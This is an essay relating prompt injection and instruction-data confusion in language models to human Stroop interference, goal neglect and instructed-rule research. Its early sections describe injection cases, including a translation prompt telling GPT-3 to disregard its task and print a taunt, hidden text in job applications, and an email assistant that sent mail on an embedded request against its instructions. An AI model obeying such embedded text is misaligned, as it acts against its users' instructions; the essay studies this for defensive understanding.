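# What cognitive interference research says about instruction-data confusion in language models

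## The failure and the comparison with human interference

Instruction-data confusion is a failure in which a language model acts on text it should only process, as though the text were an instruction. It can happen even when nobody has planted text to cause harm. For example, a user asks a model to translate a paragraph into German, the paragraph happens to contain a question, and the model answers the question.

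Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, found this failure in models of the GPT-3 and Llama 2 generation. They made German, French, Romanian and Russian versions of 817 English factual questions and asked the models to translate between English and the other languages. The models sometimes answered a question instead of translating it, even when the researchers had added nothing to it. For example, when the source sentence asked which films Australia still bans for being offensive, a model answered that Australia bans none. That answer scored 39 points on the usual automatic measure of translation quality, which counts the wording an output shares with a reference translation, while a correct translation scored 23. The researchers ended up checking whether each output finished with a question mark.

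Psychologists have long studied a similar-looking failure in people. A person who knows exactly what the task is can still feel drawn to a different, better-practised response, and sometimes gives it. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on how a language model takes in text.

### How instructions and documents reach a model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adds it to the sequence. That one sequence contains everything the model has to work with, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, any email or web page it is processing, and its own earlier output. A standard model also starts from the same internal representation of a word whether the word appears in an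 instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes giving the two kinds of text different representations from the first layer onward.

A model with only this first training continues text, and it carries out requests unreliably. Given one question, it may well produce a second, because questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Afterwards, a sentence in the form of a request is a strong cue for output that fulfils it. This makes the models useful, because the same model can translate, summarise or write code depending on what somebody just typed. Such a system is a general-purpose instruction follower, which means it takes its task from instructions in ordinary language at the moment of use. The term also covers people, such as office temps.

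Several parties contribute to the sequence, so developers mark each message with a role tag meant to show its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages are the model's own output, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as web browsers. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. These rules date from October 2025, and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for an August 2026 update concern other matters.

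The tags give the model only limited help in separating instructions from data, for two reasons. First, the model receives the tags as part of the same sequence of tokens as the text they mark. OpenAI publishes a library that converts a list of role-marked messages, roles included, into tokens. The model has to learn from training what a tag implies, and experiments are needed to find out how closely models follow the tags. Second, a tag marks a whole message. In the translation case, the request and the paragraph are both in the user's message under one tag, so the model has to infer where the request ends and the material begins. OpenAI asks its models to make a best effort at inferring such boundaries, but concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

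Spelling out the boundary between instructions and data does not always help. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client on Phi-3-medium, a smaller model. They instructed the model to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests in them. One email came from a colleague who was planning a team-building event and did not know that a model would read the message first. It asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends email.

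### Prompt injection

An embedded instruction is an instruction inside the material to be processed, and the colleague's request was an innocent example. In prompt injection, someone deliberately exploits instruction-data confusion by planting instructions in text that a model will read. Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which a user asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt.

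Willison had in mind SQL injection, an older weakness of the many websites that built database commands by joining fixed code to whatever a visitor typed. A visitor could type something that the database would run as code. Developers were building applications on GPT-3 in the same way, by joining their own instructions to a stranger's text. The fix for SQL injection is to send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, and Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for instruction and input. Injection still worked through the input field. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

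The attacker does not need access to the system. Hidden text in a job application is enough if the recruiter's software passes applications to a model for scoring. The problem also did not go away with GPT-3. Google moved Translate to its Gemini models in December 2025, and within weeks users found that it would sometimes answer a question in the source text, as The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported. Users had to add a line in English asking for an answer, so this was an injection, though mostly a playful one. It was also unreliable. The forum post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* describes a line that stopped working when its writer rephrased it, and several readers could not reproduce the effect.

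### Automatic processes and cognitive control

An automatic process starts without intention once its trigger is present and is hard to stop. Reading is the standard example, since a literate adult who looks at a short word in a familiar language reads it without deciding to. The Stroop task, named after the psychologist John Ridley Stroop, shows this best. An experimenter shows someone a colour word, such as "red", and asks for the colour of the ink. On a congruent trial, the ink is also red, so the word and the ink call for the same response. On an incongruent trial, the ink is a different colour, such as blue, so they call for different responses. People are slower and make more mistakes on incongruent trials, and this loss of speed or accuracy is called Stroop interference.

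Cognitive control is the set of processes that keep behaviour on the current goal against a stronger habitual response. When people are asked to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue, control lets most of them say "blue" after a slight delay. To do so, they have to follow an instruction they heard a minute ago instead of a reading habit they have practised for decades.

For the translating model, "translate this" corresponds to "name the ink", the embedded question to the printed word, and the readiness to answer, which comes from instruction tuning, to the habit of reading. Neither the person nor the model can skip the irrelevant part, because the person has to look at the word to see its colour and the model has to process what a sentence means in order to translate it. Sun and Miceli-Barone proposed a similar idea. Their models answered more often when the source question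 was in English, and they suggested that a question distracts a model more when it is in the language the model has seen most.

There are reasons to doubt the comparison, however. A person doing the Stroop task has two competing responses, but knows what the task is and never mistakes the printed word for a request from the experimenter. The model may instead be mistaken about who is speaking, in which case we would learn little about its error from worse performance on incongruent trials. OpenAI describes the problem this way, saying that instructions reach a model from several sources and it may follow the wrong one. Much of the human evidence also consists of response times, which have no real equivalent in a text version of the Stroop task. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares people and language models on standard cognitive tests, acknowledges this limit.

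OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses a different human comparison. It classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into acting against their own or their employer's interest, and likens it to phishing, which means sending scam emails. The comparison fits an attacker's planted instruction rather well, but it fits the translated question badly because nobody deceived anybody.

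### Two questions

There is a serious argument that any general-purpose instruction follower will have this weakness. A system that accepts any task in ordinary language must be ready to act on ordinary language, and documents are written in ordinary language too. A system with a single task does not need this readiness. Sun and Miceli-Barone prepared their questions with an older model that its makers had fine-tuned only for translation, because it had no tendency to answer them. A general system could not simply ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want embedded instructions followed. OpenAI gives the example of a coding assistant, which should normally follow the instructions in a project's own files even if the user never mentioned them. Which embedded instructions a system should follow depends on the task, and the task changes with every request.

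David C reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, the technical director argued that a language model has no inner distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. This argument rests on the model's mechanism rather than its generality, so it would apply equally to a narrow translation model that predicts tokens, and it implies nothing about people. A model also has no built-in distinction between French and English, yet it learns to keep them apart. The lack of a built-in boundary therefore means that separation can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't determine how often the model will fail.

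Evidence could therefore support one argument and not the other. If generality causes the failure, then among models of the same size and design, those trained on a wider range of instructions should confuse instructions and data more. Defences should also make models somewhat less likely to obey legitimate requests, and people should show the same weakness under comparable conditions. The claim would fail if someone built a model that could still follow its full range of instructions but ignored those embedded in data, even when an attacker changed the attack after seeing how the defence responded. The claim would also be weakened if a design change like the one in *ASIDE* removed the failure without making the model worse in other ways, since the cause would then be the design. The strongest version of the claim is already hard to reconcile with human translators, who can follow many kinds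 of instructions yet routinely translate questions without answering them.

Companies teach staff to resist social engineering with courses, warnings and simulated phishing, which means sending harmless fake scam emails to measure or train resistance. Psychologists reduce interference with practice and by changing how often conflicting trials occur. The counterpart for models is the training developers give them against injection. Willison, in his *posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, judged in June 2026 that this training appears to make attacks much harder to pull off, but he still advised against any production system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

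Showing that models can improve is therefore not enough to answer the question, because a real counterpart to human training would change the same thing in models as in people. If varied practice helps people with scams they have never seen, while repetition of one kind of scam does not, the same contrast should appear in models. Psychologists call improvement on cases unlike the practised ones transfer, and it matters more here than the score on familiar examples, because attackers do not stick to familiar examples. The failures should also be similar. A clerk who finishes a course and reports every email as suspicious has become more cautious without getting better at telling good from bad, and the same is true of a model that ignores every instruction in a document, wanted or not. A method that clearly works on people but does nothing for models would be evidence against the idea, as would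 one that works on both for unrelated reasons. The second is a real possibility, because training a model can mean adjusting its internal numbers over many thousands of examples, which is not much like an afternoon's course.

The order of this work is fairly constrained. Researchers first need to choose which human effect to compare with, because Stroop interference, mistakes about who is speaking, and successful scams predict different errors, and a loose analogy can fit any of them. They then need a measure of the model's failure that separates acting on an embedded instruction from merely doing the task badly. With both, they can run interference tests on models and check whether the errors follow the human pattern. A match would not establish the cause, so the next steps are to find out which cues a model uses to assign text to a speaker, and then to vary generality while holding other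 things fixed. Researchers can compare models with people who face social engineering only after that, because they need conditions under which the two error rates mean the same thing. The last step is to study what training works on people, how long it lasts, and which of it works on a model.

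## How automatic processes interfere in people

Psychologists have studied Stroop interference for about ninety years, and MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, counted more than 700 articles. Most theories try to explain why a printed word greatly slows people when they name its ink colour, while the ink colour barely affects how they read the word. The explanation that has held up best is that people have practised reading words far more than naming colours.

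### Stroop's experiments

Earlier researchers usually trained people to give one response to a stimulus, then asked for a different one. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) instead combined two competing stimuli in a single object. His sheets held 100 color words, drawn from red, blue, green, brown and purple. Each word appeared equally often in the other four colors and never in its own, so every item was incongruent. Congruent items, in which the word and ink match, came later, though MacLeod has heard people credit Stroop with them.

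In the first experiment, 70 students read the words aloud, both from the coloured sheets and from sheets in black ink. In the second, 100 students named the ink colours, and the comparison sheets showed solid squares of colour in the same order. MacLeod later repeated the two experiments with 50 and 40 people. The average times for 100 items were:

| Task | No conflict | Conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
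| Reading words, Stroop | 41.0 s | 43.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Reading words, MacLeod | 41.2 s | 41.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Naming colours, Stroop | 63.3 s | 110.3 s | 47.0 s |
| Naming colours, MacLeod | 59.8 s | 102.3 s | 42.5 s |

By Stroop's standard the 2.3 seconds was too small to be reliable, while the 47 seconds was a slowdown of 74 percent.

Nearly all of this interference is delay. Stroop told people to correct every mistake, so a student who began to read the word and then switched to the colour lost time but ended up with the right answer. In the conflict condition, 59 percent of the students left mistakes uncorrected, and those students averaged 2.6 such mistakes in 200 responses. Across the whole group, that is fewer than one response in a hundred. A language model that answers a question instead of translating it has left a mistake uncorrected, which people in Stroop's experiment rarely did.

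Stroop attributed the asymmetry to training. Literate adults have read words all their lives, and a written word nearly always calls for the same response, whereas a colour has been associated with many responses, such as naming it, admiring something or reaching for it. A third experiment supported this view. Thirty-two students practised naming the inks of conflicting words for eight days, which reduced the interference without removing it. Afterwards the ink colours interfered with their reading, and the time they needed to read 50 coloured words rose from 19.4 seconds before the practice to 34.8. The old reading habit recovered quickly, and a day later the time had fallen to 22.0 seconds.

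### From two kinds of process to a matter of degree

Two findings count against the simplest explanation of the asymmetry, which is that the word interferes because people read words faster than they name colours. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, put the time to read a colour word at roughly 350 to 450 milliseconds and the time to name a patch of colour at 550 to 650. If this difference caused the asymmetry, giving the colour a head start should reverse the effect, but it does not, even when the colour appears 400 milliseconds before the word. MacLeod and MacDonald (2000), in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, describe another test, in which the words were upside down and backwards. People read these words much more slowly than they named the inks, yet the words interfered with colour naming as much as normally printed words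 do.

In 1975 Michael Posner and Charles Snyder proposed an account based on the difference between automatic and controlled processes. A controlled process needs attention and happens only when a person intends it. Cohen and colleagues reduce the account to three assumptions: reading is automatic, colour naming is controlled, and when two processes produce conflicting outputs, one of them slows down. Someone naming colours reads the words anyway, so there is a conflict. Someone reading words doesn't intend to name colours, so no colour name competes with the word.

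Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, concluded that detection becomes automatic through consistent practice, in which the same thing always calls for the same response. On each trial of their search task, participants memorised four consonants and then looked for them in 20 frames, each of which showed two letters for a fifth of a second. The targets always came from one set of nine consonants and the distractors from another. Across 1,500 trials, the detection rate rose from just over 50 percent to about 90 percent, and false alarms fell from about 12 percent to 3 percent. Participants said that after about 600 trials they no longer rehearsed the four letters. In related experiments, where a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next, the search was much harder, and every additional letter made it harder still.

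After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants. Detection fell below its level before any practice. Participants had originally needed about 900 trials to reach 90 percent, and after the swap they needed about 2,100 to reach it again. Only four people took part, but the setback was large, and knowing the new rule did not stop the old habit.

Something similar may apply to language models, because instruction tuning is close to consistent practice. A model would get varied practice if the same request sometimes called for an answer and sometimes for a translation, depending on where it appeared. The human result suggests that consistent practice should produce the stronger habit, but it cannot show that the habit forms in models as it does in people.

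Shiffrin and Schneider regarded automatic and controlled processing as different in kind. A 1988 experiment by Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar made this view hard to maintain for the Stroop task. They wanted to vary practice directly. Comparing children who read well with children who read badly would not have separated practice from age, because, as *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019) notes, literacy training usually goes with age. MacLeod and Dunbar instead taught adults a skill that nobody had, which was to call each of four unfamiliar shapes by its own colour name, such as "blue" or "green". The participants practised on white shapes for 20 days. On three of those days, they also saw the shapes in conflicting colours and had to give the shape's name on some trials and the actual colour on others.

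After one day and 72 trials per shape, participants took more than 100 milliseconds longer to name shapes than to name colours. A conflicting colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the colour. After five days and 504 trials per shape, shapes and colours each interfered with naming the other. After 20 days and 2,520 trials per shape, the shapes interfered strongly with colour naming, and the colours had little or no effect on shape naming.

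In Stroop's task, colour naming looks like a controlled process because words disturb it. In MacLeod and Dunbar's experiment, the competing task was shape naming instead of word reading. On the first day, colour naming looked automatic by the same test, because it disturbed shape naming and shapes did not disturb it. MacLeod and Dunbar concluded that automaticity is a matter of degree, that people acquire it through practice, and that the direction of interference depends on which of the two tasks is more automatic. The new habit also survived a period without practice, according to *Does a non-practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time* (2023).

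So it is more useful to ask how strong a language model's tendency to follow instructions is, compared with the response the task requires, than to ask whether that tendency is automatic. Its relative strength could differ between translation, summarising and a task the model has hardly ever encountered.

### A model with two pathways

Cohen and colleagues built a small neural network to show how different amounts of practice could produce these results. It has one input unit for each colour and one for each word. Colour and word signals pass through separate sets of intermediate units, but both pathways end at the same two output units, which stand for saying "red" and saying "green". The pathways interfere with each other because they share these outputs.

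The researchers trained the network on colours alone and on words alone, presenting the words ten times as often. Training strengthened the connections that led to the right response, so the word pathway became stronger. The researchers never presented a word and a colour together during training, assuming that people rarely meet such combinations in ordinary life.

Two more units represent the task, one for naming colours and one for reading words. When switched on, each raises the gain of its pathway, meaning how strongly the pathway responds to input. An intermediate unit turns its total input x into an output of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that is steep around zero and almost flat far below it. With its task unit off, an intermediate unit has a resting input of about -4, where extra input barely changes the output. Switching the task unit on raises the resting input to zero, where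 the same extra input changes the output much more.

However, the unattended pathway still passes on some activation. In the trained network, a word adds 2.63 to its intermediate unit, which raises an unattended unit from -4 to -1.37 and gives an output of 0.20. A colour adds only 2.20, so its unit's output is 0.14 when unattended, compared with 0.90 when attended. The word pathway also has stronger connections from the intermediate units to the outputs, which further increases the difference between the effects of an unattended word and an unattended colour.

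In the last step, the possible responses compete. Activation builds up over many cycles, and the network keeps a running total of evidence for each response. A response gains evidence according to how much more active its output unit is than the most active competing unit. The network produces the first response whose total reaches a fixed threshold, and the number of cycles this takes represents the reaction time. Random noise makes some trials slower than others.

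In a simplified example with invented numbers, the word pathway has a strength of 3 and the colour pathway a strength of 1. Because the task is to name the colour, the task unit multiplies the colour signal by some gain and leaves the word signal unchanged. At each step, the evidence for the correct colour is the gain times 1, plus 3 if the word agrees or minus 3 if it conflicts.

| Illustrative trial | Gain of 4 | Gain of 2 |
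|---|---|---|
| Colour with no word | 4 | 2 |
| Congruent word | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Incongruent word | 4 - 3 = +1 | 2 - 3 = -1 |

At a gain of 4, the evidence on an incongruent trial still favours the colour, but by only 1 unit per step. If a response needs 28 units of evidence, this trial takes 28 steps, compared with 7 for a colour with no word and 4 for a congruent trial. The person answers correctly but slowly. At a gain of 2, the evidence favours the word, and the person wrongly reads it aloud. The same rule explains why colours hardly affect reading. With a gain of 4 on the word pathway, the word contributes 12 units per step, and the colour can only change this to 11 or 13.

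In this account, slowness and error therefore come from the same competition, and the gain determines which occurs. The gain can fall for several reasons, including goal neglect, in which people know the task but fail to act on it. People answer congruent trials correctly whether the gain is high or low, so accuracy on those trials can't be used to tell whether control has weakened. Tests of language models have the same limitation if the embedded instruction matches what the model would have done anyway.

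The actual network reproduced the main human findings. It read words faster than it named colours, words slowed its colour naming, and colours hardly affected its reading. When the researchers added a third pathway for shapes and gave it as much practice per shape as MacLeod and Dunbar's participants had, the direction of interference reversed, as it had in people. This reversal did not require the connections in the colour pathway to weaken.

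The network did not fit the human data perfectly. To match people's speed early in practice, the researchers had to add a slower, indirect route for unfamiliar tasks. They also adjusted the strength of attention separately for some experiments. When two pathways were about equally strong, the network showed much less mutual interference than people did after five days of practice. So the network shows that practice and a task signal are enough to produce the general pattern, but it is weaker evidence that people's minds work this way in detail.

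Researchers also disagree about why people are usually a little faster on congruent trials, where the word agrees with the ink. The gain is perhaps 20 to 50 milliseconds, compared with a loss of about 100 milliseconds when the word conflicts. The network produces both effects from one mechanism, and Cohen and colleagues trace the difference in size mainly to the S-shaped curve. MacLeod and MacDonald suspect that the gain comes from people accidentally reading the word. On a congruent trial this quickly gives the right answer, so the experimenter counts a reading error as fast colour naming. They tested this with bilingual people. The word "red" in red ink made them faster to say "red", but the French word "rouge" in red ink slowed them down, although it means the same thing.

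Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained two networks together. One learned to earn rewards on the task, and the other learned to predict the first one's behaviour while staying as simple as possible. In a Stroop task with more word-reading trials than colour-naming trials, the simple network came to respond only to the word, ignoring both the ink colour and the cue that gave the task. This habit of disregarding instructions was not designed in, but arose from the pressure for simplicity. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that the other network had to override the habit, and did so most on incongruent colour-naming trials.

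For the translating model in the earlier example, the task unit would correspond to the effect of "translate this". The account predicts that the model will answer instead of translating when the instruction is too weak to overcome a strong habit. Practice with translating and a stronger task signal should both help.

In an experiment by Dunbar that Cohen and colleagues describe, people named pictures of five animals, each with a word printed on it. A word interfered more if it was a possible answer in the task. People took 657 milliseconds in the control condition, 748 when the word named an animal outside the set of five, and 781 when it named one of the other four. This suggests that a translating model, which can produce any text, might be more prone to interference than a model that can only choose between a few labels.

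The comparison is less secure because Cohen and colleagues give their network its task from outside. They assume that another part of the mind, which they do not model, has already read and understood the instructions. The printed word can therefore compete with the colour, but it can never change the task. In a language model, an embedded instruction might switch the model to a different task instead of competing with the one it was given, such as translation, and that would not be Stroop interference.

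### How control responds to conflict

The 1990 network also does not explain what sets the gain. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, objected that theories of this kind relied on something like a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They proposed that the brain monitors itself for conflict, meaning the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses. When conflict is high, the monitor signals the control systems, which then strengthen their influence on the task.

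Several findings fit this proposal. In the Stroop task, people show more interference on the first one or two trials of a block than later. In many speeded tasks, they slow down after a mistake and become more accurate. They also show less interference when incongruent trials are common than when they are rare. Bugg (2012), in *Dissociating Levels of Cognitive Control*, compares this last case to students who learn after a few lectures that a neighbour will have Facebook open, and prepare to ignore the screen before it distracts them.

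Botvinick and colleagues also relied on brain scans, which show that the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is more active during incongruent Stroop trials than during congruent ones. It is also more active in other tasks where people must hold back a habitual response, must choose between equally acceptable responses, or tend to make errors. These findings are consistent with the idea that the region detects conflict. But MacLeod and MacDonald pointed out that, in the studies that allowed the comparison, the region was also more active on congruent trials than on control trials, even though the word and the colour call for the same response on congruent trials. They thought it more likely that the region keeps attention on the right source of information.

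The best-known behavioural evidence is conflict adaptation, in which interference is smaller after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. Gabriele Gratton, Michael Coles and Emanuel Donchin reported it in 1992 in the flanker task, where a person responds to the middle item in a row and ignores the items on either side. The University of Nottingham's *Interference tasks and cognitive control* stresses that a flanker trial is incongruent only if the middle item and its neighbours call for different responses, not if they merely look different.

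To see how this could work with the illustrative numbers, suppose an incongruent trial raises the gain from 4 to 5. The next incongruent trial then yields 5 - 3 = 2 units of evidence per step instead of 1, and takes 14 steps instead of 28. A congruent trial yields 8 units per step instead of 7, so it takes almost as many steps as before. The extra control therefore shrinks the difference in steps between the two kinds of trial.

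The main dispute is whether control needs to change at all. In a Stroop task with only two colours, red and green, the word and the ink either both repeat or both change when consecutive trials are of the same type, congruent or incongruent. When the trial type changes, exactly one of the two repeats. People tend to be slow on these partial repetitions, probably because the repeated feature brings back the previous combination. This alone would make interference look smaller after conflict, even if the gain stayed fixed. Ulrich Mayr, Edward Awh and Paul Laurey raised a version of this objection in 2003. In their flanker experiments, the effect came from exact repetitions and disappeared when the design ruled these out.

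The effect of frequent incongruent trials has a similar weakness. If the word "red" usually appears in green ink, people can learn to say "green" when they see it, without getting better at ignoring words. Later experiments therefore used more stimuli, excluded repetitions and balanced how often each word appeared with each colour. Some still found conflict adaptation, though the effect varied considerably between tasks. Control probably rises after conflict in some conditions, but the simple two-colour experiments overstate the increase.

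The two explanations predict different results with new material. If people raise their control after conflict, they should also do better with words and colours they have not just seen, but if they only remember particular combinations, they should do better only with those. Either explanation could also apply when a language model does not follow an embedded instruction after processing a similar one, and tests that repeat the same examples cannot distinguish between them.

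## Choosing the human effect that matches the failure

Stroop interference, the obvious comparison, may not fit a model that answers a question instead of translating it. A person naming ink colours always knows the rule, but the model may have misidentified which text sets the task.

Suppose one of the cards in a Stroop task reads "now read the words instead". A participant might well hesitate, wondering whether the experimenter had changed the task, and could settle it by asking. Asking wouldn't help someone who is struggling to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in blue, because they already know what the task is.

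These two kinds of difficulty should produce different errors. If responses compete, a model should fail more often when the embedded instruction calls for something it has practised often, such as answering a simple factual question. If the model is mistaken about authority, its errors should depend on signs of who is speaking, such as wording and position, however odd the request. The early injections against GPT-3 could fit either explanation. Printing a taunt is not a well-practised way to finish a translation, which seems to favour mistaken authority, but obeying commands is well practised, whatever the command. If the habit that competes with the task is obedience in general, error rates on incongruent trials alone can't show which difficulty caused the failures.

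### Four places where the failure can start

In the earlier example of the simulated email client, the model sent a colleague the requested confirmation against its instructions. At least four things could have gone wrong. Processing the request may have made the model ready to send the confirmation before anything determined whether it should. The model may have misattributed the colleague's sentence to the user. It may have attributed the sentence correctly but failed to maintain its original goal. Or it may have maintained the goal but accepted a reason to depart from it, for example that a helpful assistant would save the user the trouble.

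These four steps divide up the problem, but a model may not go through them as separate stages. Processing the request is not an error, since the task requires it. The division is still useful because each step has a different human counterpart. Judging the source corresponds to source monitoring, which is how people keep track of who said what. Accepting a reason corresponds to persuasion and obedience. The other two counterparts, goal neglect and interference from rules that people have only heard, are less well known but are the better candidates for innocent cases like the translated question.

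### Rules that people have only heard

A new rule can interfere with what people are doing within seconds of their hearing it, without the years of practice that make reading interfere with colour naming. In *Instruction-based task-rule congruency effects*, Liefooghe, Wenke and De Houwer gave students a rule for later use, such as pressing the left key for N and the right key for P. Before using it, the students did another task with the same letters and keys, pressing one key for upright print and the other for italics, regardless of the letter. After 4, 8 or 16 of these trials, a green letter appeared and the students had to apply the rule. Each rule used new characters and was applied only once, so the students had never practised it.

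If upright print meant the left key, an upright N was congruent, because the waiting rule also assigned N to the left, and an italic N was incongruent. The 52 students took 726 milliseconds on congruent trials and 750 on incongruent ones, with error rates of 4 and 7 percent. A group who did the print task by saying "left" or "right" aloud also slowed, although their errors did not reliably increase. The rule had apparently linked N to the idea of left rather than to a particular finger. One sentence on a screen was enough to slow the students by 24 milliseconds. That is small beside the 100 or so that a conflicting colour word adds, and the students were nearly always right even on incongruent trials.

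The effect also resembles Stroop interference in that a rule people have only been told speeds them up when it agrees with the task and slows them down when it conflicts. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* found this by comparing congruent and incongruent trials with neutral ones.

In *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice*, Wenke, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) compared rules that people had only heard with rules they had also used. In each of 20 blocks, 25 students learned which key to press for each of four new symbols. They saw three symbols at a time, responded to the middle one and ignored its neighbours. In half of the blocks, two of the four symbols appeared only as neighbours, so the students never used the rules for them.

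Even so, in the first four trials after the instructions, before any neighbour had called for a response, the students were 27 milliseconds slower if the neighbours' rule conflicted with the middle symbol's. For symbols that appeared only as neighbours, the slowdown fell to 18 milliseconds in the rest of the first half of the block and to 4 in the second half. For symbols that the students also responded to, it stayed at about 20. Part of this difference arose because the students were slower overall in the blocks where every symbol could call for a response, and slower responses tend to show more interference. When the researchers matched response speeds, the average effects were similar, at 12 and 14 milliseconds, but the effect of the unused rules still faded from 18 milliseconds to 6.

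Nachshon Meiran and colleagues saw a possible flaw in designs like Liefooghe's. People might occasionally apply the waiting rule by mistake during the other task, and so practise it. In 2015 they introduced a procedure called NEXT, which adds a phase between receiving the rule and using it. In this phase the symbols appear, but the person presses the same key every time to move to the next screen. People are slower to press it when the rule assigns the symbol on the screen to the other key. Written instructions are enough to cause this slowing. In *How Does the (Re)Presentation of Instructions Influence Their Implementation?*, people who had read only a verbal label for the pictures showed the effect when pictures they had not yet seen appeared. This helps the comparison with models, since an embedded instruction usually consists of words alone.

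Not every experiment has shown the effect. In 2008, Florian Waszak, Dorit Wenke and Marcel Brass found interference only from rules that people had already carried out. Wenke and colleagues suspect that the participants had too many rules to hold in mind at once.

The most important limit is that people have to intend to use the rule. In their second experiment, Liefooghe and colleagues divided 72 students into four equal groups. One group expected to apply the rule, as before. The other three only had to remember it. At the end of each run, one of these groups recognised the rule on the screen, one recognised it when the experimenter read it aloud, and one recited it. Only the group that expected to apply the rule showed interference. A null result in a group of 18 is weak evidence, but the other three groups also showed no sign of the effect when the researchers pooled their 54 students.

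Wenke and colleagues describe earlier work in which the effect typically disappeared when people seldom had to carry out the rule. It also disappeared when a second task took up working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently using. Psychologists call this kind of response a prepared reflex. It starts automatically when the trigger appears, but only because the person prepared for it.

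This limit matters more than the effect does for the comparison with models. A model that summarises or translates a document is in the position of the students who only had to remember the rule, because it has to reproduce what the embedded instruction says without carrying it out. Those students remembered the rule without becoming measurably ready to act on it. So people seem to have some separation between understanding an instruction and preparing to follow it, and the translating model's failure suggests that it separates the two less well. If that is right, these experiments are more useful as a standard for judging models than as an explanation of why models fail.

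The separation in people may not be complete. In *Instructing somebody else to act*, participants who gave an instruction to another person showed interference from it, whether the other person had to carry it out or only memorise it. Another experiment in the same paper found no effect, so this is weak evidence.

The human effect also might not extend to the kind of instruction that causes problems for models. *On the Assimilation of Instructions* found that merely instructed links between a stimulus and a response produce the effect, but links between a stimulus and a task do not. An instruction like "Answer this question" is closer to a task than to a key press.

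The readiness that causes interference is also useful. In *The instruction-based congruency effect predicts task execution efficiency*, Braem, Deltomme and Liefooghe (2019) found that people who showed more interference from a rule they had yet to apply were faster when they later applied it.

### Knowing the rule without following it

John Duncan and colleagues described goal neglect in 1996. In their task, pairs of letters and digits flash past, and the person reports the letters on one side, ignores the digits, and changes sides when a certain cue appears. According to *Binet's Error*, experimenters check carefully that people understand and remember these instructions, yet many people make no attempt to follow the rule even though they can state it. The researchers built the task for patients with frontal lobe damage, but as *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community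 Sample* notes, they found the same failure in ordinary people.

Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured how common this neglect is. They gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each, showed every rule for 30 seconds, and questioned people until they had all the rules right. A new display then appeared about every two seconds. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. People neglected 28 percent of the rules, and in 65 percent of those cases they could still state the rule correctly at the end. In roughly 18 percent of all cases, then, a person knew a rule and hardly ever followed it. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and at that pace some people may have been trying to follow the rule and failing.

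In earlier experiments by the same group, people neglected a rule more often when the instructions described more rules in total, even if they knew that the additional rules would not apply in that block of trials. Duncan and colleagues conclude that this neglect arises when people turn instructions into a plan of action, and has little to do with how demanding a single trial is.

Developers often give a model a long list of rules, most of which don't apply to the current document. If models neglect goals as people do, adding irrelevant rules should make them more likely to obey an instruction embedded in the document. Research on merely instructed rules suggests the opposite, because an unused rule disrupted people less when their working memory was loaded. Lengthening a model's instructions without changing the document could therefore help distinguish the two effects.

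Michael Kane and Randall Engle connected goal neglect to the Stroop task in 2003. They compared people with high and low working-memory capacity, the ability to keep information available despite distraction. When most trials were congruent, people with low capacity made more errors on the rare incongruent ones. In such a series, reading the word nearly always gives the right answer, so people get little reminder of the goal. When congruent trials were few or absent, capacity was related to speed instead of errors.

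*Goal neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity* (2012) supports the same conclusion, since only a printed Stroop task with many congruent trials produced interference that correlated significantly with capacity. Reminding people of the goal during the task also removes the link between capacity and errors. A person can therefore fail an incongruent trial because they lost track of the goal, or remember the goal but respond slowly because overcoming the word takes time.

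Averages can hide which of these happened, so *Goal neglect and inhibitory limitations* (1999) recommends looking at how much performance varies. Someone who occasionally loses the goal should do well on most trials and very badly on a few, while someone who is poor at holding back the habit should do a little worse throughout. Researchers can check a model the same way by running the same request many times, although they would have to allow for the randomness that developers usually build into the choice of each token.

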